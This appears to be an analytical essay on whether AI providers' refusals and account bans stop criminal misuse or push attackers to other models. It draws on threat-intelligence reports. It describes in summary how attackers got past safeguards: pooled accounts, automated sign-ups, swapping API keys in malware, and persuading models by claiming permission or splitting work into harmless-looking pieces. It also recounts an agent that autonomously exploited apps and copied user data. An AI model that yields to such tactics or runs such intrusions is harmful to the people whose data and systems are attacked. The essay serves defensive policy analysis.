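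A single theft can expose many AI keys. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to different AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), warned that the compromise could have exposed many victims' keys.

Criminals also sell stolen logins to mainstream AI services, according to Rapid7. Buyers at the cheap end of the market don't need a special criminal model, and Rapid7 judged that free tools and stolen access were often the default there.

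Other attackers create accounts in bulk. Google's May report describes a Chinese group, UNC6201, trying to use a public script that signs up for premium AI accounts, bypasses checks against automated registration, and immediately cancels each subscription. Another group, UNC5673, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Banning one account in such a pool removes only a small part of the group's access. Spreading requests over many accounts can also hide a pattern that would stand out in one.

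These are direct responses to enforcement, and Google says the automated sign-ups protect attackers' activity from account bans. They are therefore better evidence of displacement than most of what sellers advertise. But the attackers' aim was to keep using Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, where the provider could log their requests and find them again.

### Which products a provider can cut off

In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no homegrown criminal models running on criminals' own infrastructure. They thought this was because training a competitive model takes enormous resources, while jailbreaking an existing one takes a few paragraphs of text. They acknowledged that anyone could download and run an uncensored model, but judged that none was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox.

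As long as sellers make that choice, providers keep some control over the underground market. This is clearest when criminals build an API key into malware so it can get instructions from a model during an attack. Ciancaglini and Sancho call the provider's ability to revoke that key "effectively a kill switch". Attackers have started to plan for this. Google examined PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that queries Gemini, and found that its operators could send it a new key while it was running. Google disabled the accounts involved, but revoking one key would not have been enough.

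A ban on a wrapper can cut off all of its customers, including people the provider has never identified. The ban works until the seller finds another account, key or model. That may take minutes for a seller with a pool of accounts, and much longer for one whose jailbreak works on only one model.

None of this applies to a product that runs on downloaded weights, as the original WormGPT and FreedomGPT did. Server and website hosts, payment processors and the police could still have acted against such products. Public exposure was enough to make Morais shut WormGPT down.

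More sellers could switch to open-weight models as these improve, since they would lose less by abandoning commercial ones. Rapid7 reports that some sellers at the expensive end of the market already claim to host their own models to depend less on mainstream providers. Xanthorox's developer made the same claim.

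## Do attackers who are refused or banned carry on with another model?

In a few cases, investigators could see what an attacker did after a model refused to help. These attackers mostly carried on, sometimes with another model. Only one case involved a ban that might have prompted a switch.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The request already contained six lines of attack, including complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents and accusations of far-right links. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report. The report followed much the same outline as the plan and described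 a campaign already under way.

The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. It may have caused no delay at all, since the user had a fairly complete plan before asking.

OpenAI searched for the campaign online and found one of its hashtags on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, the posts on X typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

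These figures do not show that doing without ChatGPT hurt the campaign. In the same report, OpenAI describes a Russia-linked user who generated seven posts with one prompt. One post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Audience size seems to have mattered far more than which model wrote the text.

It is also unclear which model replaced ChatGPT, if any did. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its models made them. In a separate monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim does not connect either model to the Takaichi campaign. The user's reports describe routine use of locally run models, many of them Chinese, for monitoring, translation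 and writing, so the operation probably already had alternatives to ChatGPT.

### What attackers' own logs show

In a study published on 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos researchers read prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines, which ran coding tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. One Spanish-speaking attacker had built an AI agent to look for flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging app. The model refused, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model.

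The uncensored model did the work quickly. Once the attacker had settled on a method, the agent went through a list of apps by itself and exploited real flaws in them. In at least one case it copied a database of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, then prepared a withdrawal. The replacement was less capable than the original model, but it was more useful to the attacker for this task because the original had refused to help.

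Most of the attackers did not need to switch, because the model complied when they said they had permission or divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. Some stayed even when a model resisted. One person, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model started to object only after it had supplied the basic tool, and the attacker kept arguing with it.

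Stricter refusals might drive more attackers away, but they would also affect professional security testers. In *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew that it was hard "to see a path forward" that would support those testers and still keep criminals out.

Talos could study these people only because they had exposed their files by mistake. They used mostly closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). That finding is partly a result of where Talos looked. It studied coding tools that save logs on the user's machine, so it would more easily miss attackers who had already left those tools for a self-hosted model. Talos also doesn't say how many attackers it studied or how many met a refusal, so its one detailed example of a switch can't show how often attackers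 switch.

### A possible switch after a ban

Unit 42 came closest to documenting an attacker switching models after a ban. In July 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's home directory to the internet. The hacker had DeepSeek pick and attack targets without supervision, and had also set up Codex and Claude Code through a proxy that made the requests harder to trace.

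OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after further attempts it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek.

That explanation is plausible, but Unit 42 does not say whether the hacker started using DeepSeek before or after OpenAI closed the account. The hacker had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, which suggests they were comparing products. They may also have kept using Codex. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, but it noted a correlation between the folders where the hacker had given Codex full access and the attacks that succeeded.

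DeepSeek's unsupervised attacks on two software products failed because the targets it found did not have the settings that the exploits needed. Unit 42 thinks weaker default settings would have let the attacks succeed. A better model might have failed on the same targets, so the failures don't show that DeepSeek was inadequate. The hacker stole data from three organisations and executed commands on 11 servers in attacks run manually. The hacker also reached DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek could have closed that account too.

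### Using two models from the start

Some attackers combine models without any sign that a refusal or ban led them to do so. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used one commercial model to plan attacks and write tools, and another for help moving through particular networks.

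AWS did not name the models. Independent researchers linked the tools to Claude and DeepSeek, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian-speaking threat actor uses AI toolkits to breach 600+ Fortinet firewalls*. CyberInsider reports that one of the attacker's programs queried both models during live intrusions to plan next steps and rank targets.

If one provider had banned this attacker, they would already have had the other model to use, but they might still have lost a good deal. AWS found that the attacker could not debug a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the plan, and moved on when a target was well defended. Someone that dependent on AI has little skill to make up for a weaker model.

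### Why these cases do not give a rate

Investigators can see what a user does after a refusal more easily than after a ban, because the user's next attempt is often recorded in the same log, which a ban would end.

These investigations began with people who were active enough to attract attention or careless enough to expose their files. None took a list of banned attackers and followed everyone on it. Anyone who gave up after a refusal or a ban would not appear, so the cases make persistence look more common than it is.

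### An invented example

Even a reliable count of the attackers who carried on would not measure how much misuse a ban prevents, because some may be less productive afterwards. As an invented example, suppose a provider bans 100 equally productive attackers. Twenty stop, 30 return on new accounts and work as before, and 50 move to another model that makes them 40% as productive. If each attacker's earlier output counts as 1, misuse falls from 100 to 30 + 50 × 0.4 = 50, so the ban halves misuse even though 80 of the 100 attackers carried on.

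If the other model instead makes the 50 who moved 90% as productive, misuse falls only to 30 + 50 × 0.9 = 75. People make the same choices in both cases, but the ban reduces misuse by half as much here because the replacement is better.

If *q* is the productivity of those who moved, relative to what it was before, total misuse after the ban is 30 + 50*q*. It returns to 100 only if they become 40% more productive (*q* = 1.4). That could happen if the old model had refused much of their work, as it did for the attacker in the Telegram case.

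The quality gap also determines how much a provider gains by keeping banned users from opening new accounts. If the 30 who returned had to use the other model too, misuse would fall from 50 to 32 in the first version of the example, but only from 75 to 72 in the second.

Real attackers vary in productivity. If a few skilled people do most of the harm and are also the best at getting a replacement model to work, a ban prevents less harm than these figures suggest.

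### How far behind are open-weight models?

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, gives the newest estimate of the gap in hacking ability. It found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is at the long end of AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, but the two groups used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap grew. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

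The October figure may already be out of date. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. However, AISI disabled the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, so a criminal with an ordinary account would probably not get the same help.

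A gap of a given number of months matters more for some tasks than for others, so it does not translate directly into a value of *q*. A model half a year behind is probably about as useful for writing a phishing email, but the loss is greater for a long attack. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them to test with.

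DeepSeek's low prices offset some of this. By AISI's figures, an attacker could run V4 Pro on the simulated attack about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, though the extra runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

For some serious attacks, open-weight models are already good enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wanted only such exploits would lose little if GLM-5.3 were the only model available to them.

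An attacker limited to an ordinary computer faces a larger gap. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the leading models by up to a year.

### What research on other crimes suggests

Criminologists have long asked whether preventing crime in one place just moves it to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better lighting and security cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of possible side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and in 27% the benefit spread beyond what the measure had targeted. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to other places with the amount prevented, and the amount that moved tended to be smaller.

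Johnson, Guerette and Bowers (2014) similarly concluded in a later review, *Crime Displacement*, that displacement is far from inevitable and that benefits are at least as likely to spread.

This is a reason to doubt that bans achieve nothing, but attackers may be able to change models more easily than burglars can change districts. A burglar has to travel to the new district and learn which houses are easy targets, while an attacker whose software already connects to several models may only have to change a setting. Much of the research also concerns crime that moves between places, which police records can reveal. An attacker who changes models may keep the same victims and methods, and no public record would show the change.

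Switching models is sometimes harder than changing a setting. Prompts that work on one model may fail on another, and self-hosting a good model is expensive. Warnings on criminal forums about terminated Claude accounts may also discourage people who have not yet been banned.

### What bans expose and what they hide

Bans that don't stop attackers can still cause them expense and extra work. An attacker may have to buy a new account, pay for a proxy or rewrite prompts for a different model, as the developer of Xanthorox may have had to do after Google disabled the tool's accounts.

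The investigations behind bans also expose people and infrastructure that no AI provider controls. Starting from one ChatGPT account, OpenAI found signs of an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. It also found an X account that had attacked Takaichi and Chinese dissidents. Social media companies can use such findings to remove accounts, whichever model wrote the posts.

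But OpenAI learned much of this because the user still had access. If it had banned the user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign, it would not have seen the status report two weeks later. Waiting gives a provider more information, but it also lets the attacker keep getting some help, which in this case included editing reports.

When a ban pushes an attacker to a self-hosted model, the provider loses this source of information and can easily overestimate what its bans achieve. In the invented example, misuse on its own service falls from 100 to 30, because only the attackers with new accounts remain. The provider sees a 70% fall whether total misuse has fallen by 50% or 25%. If it doesn't detect the new accounts, it sees a 100% fall.

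When a provider loses sight of an attacker, others may still be able to see them. In the case Unit 42 described, DeepSeek received the requests and could have investigated them. AWS, Talos and Unit 42 got their evidence from files that attackers had left exposed online. If a more careful attacker uses a self-hosted model, investigators may have only the traces on victims' systems.
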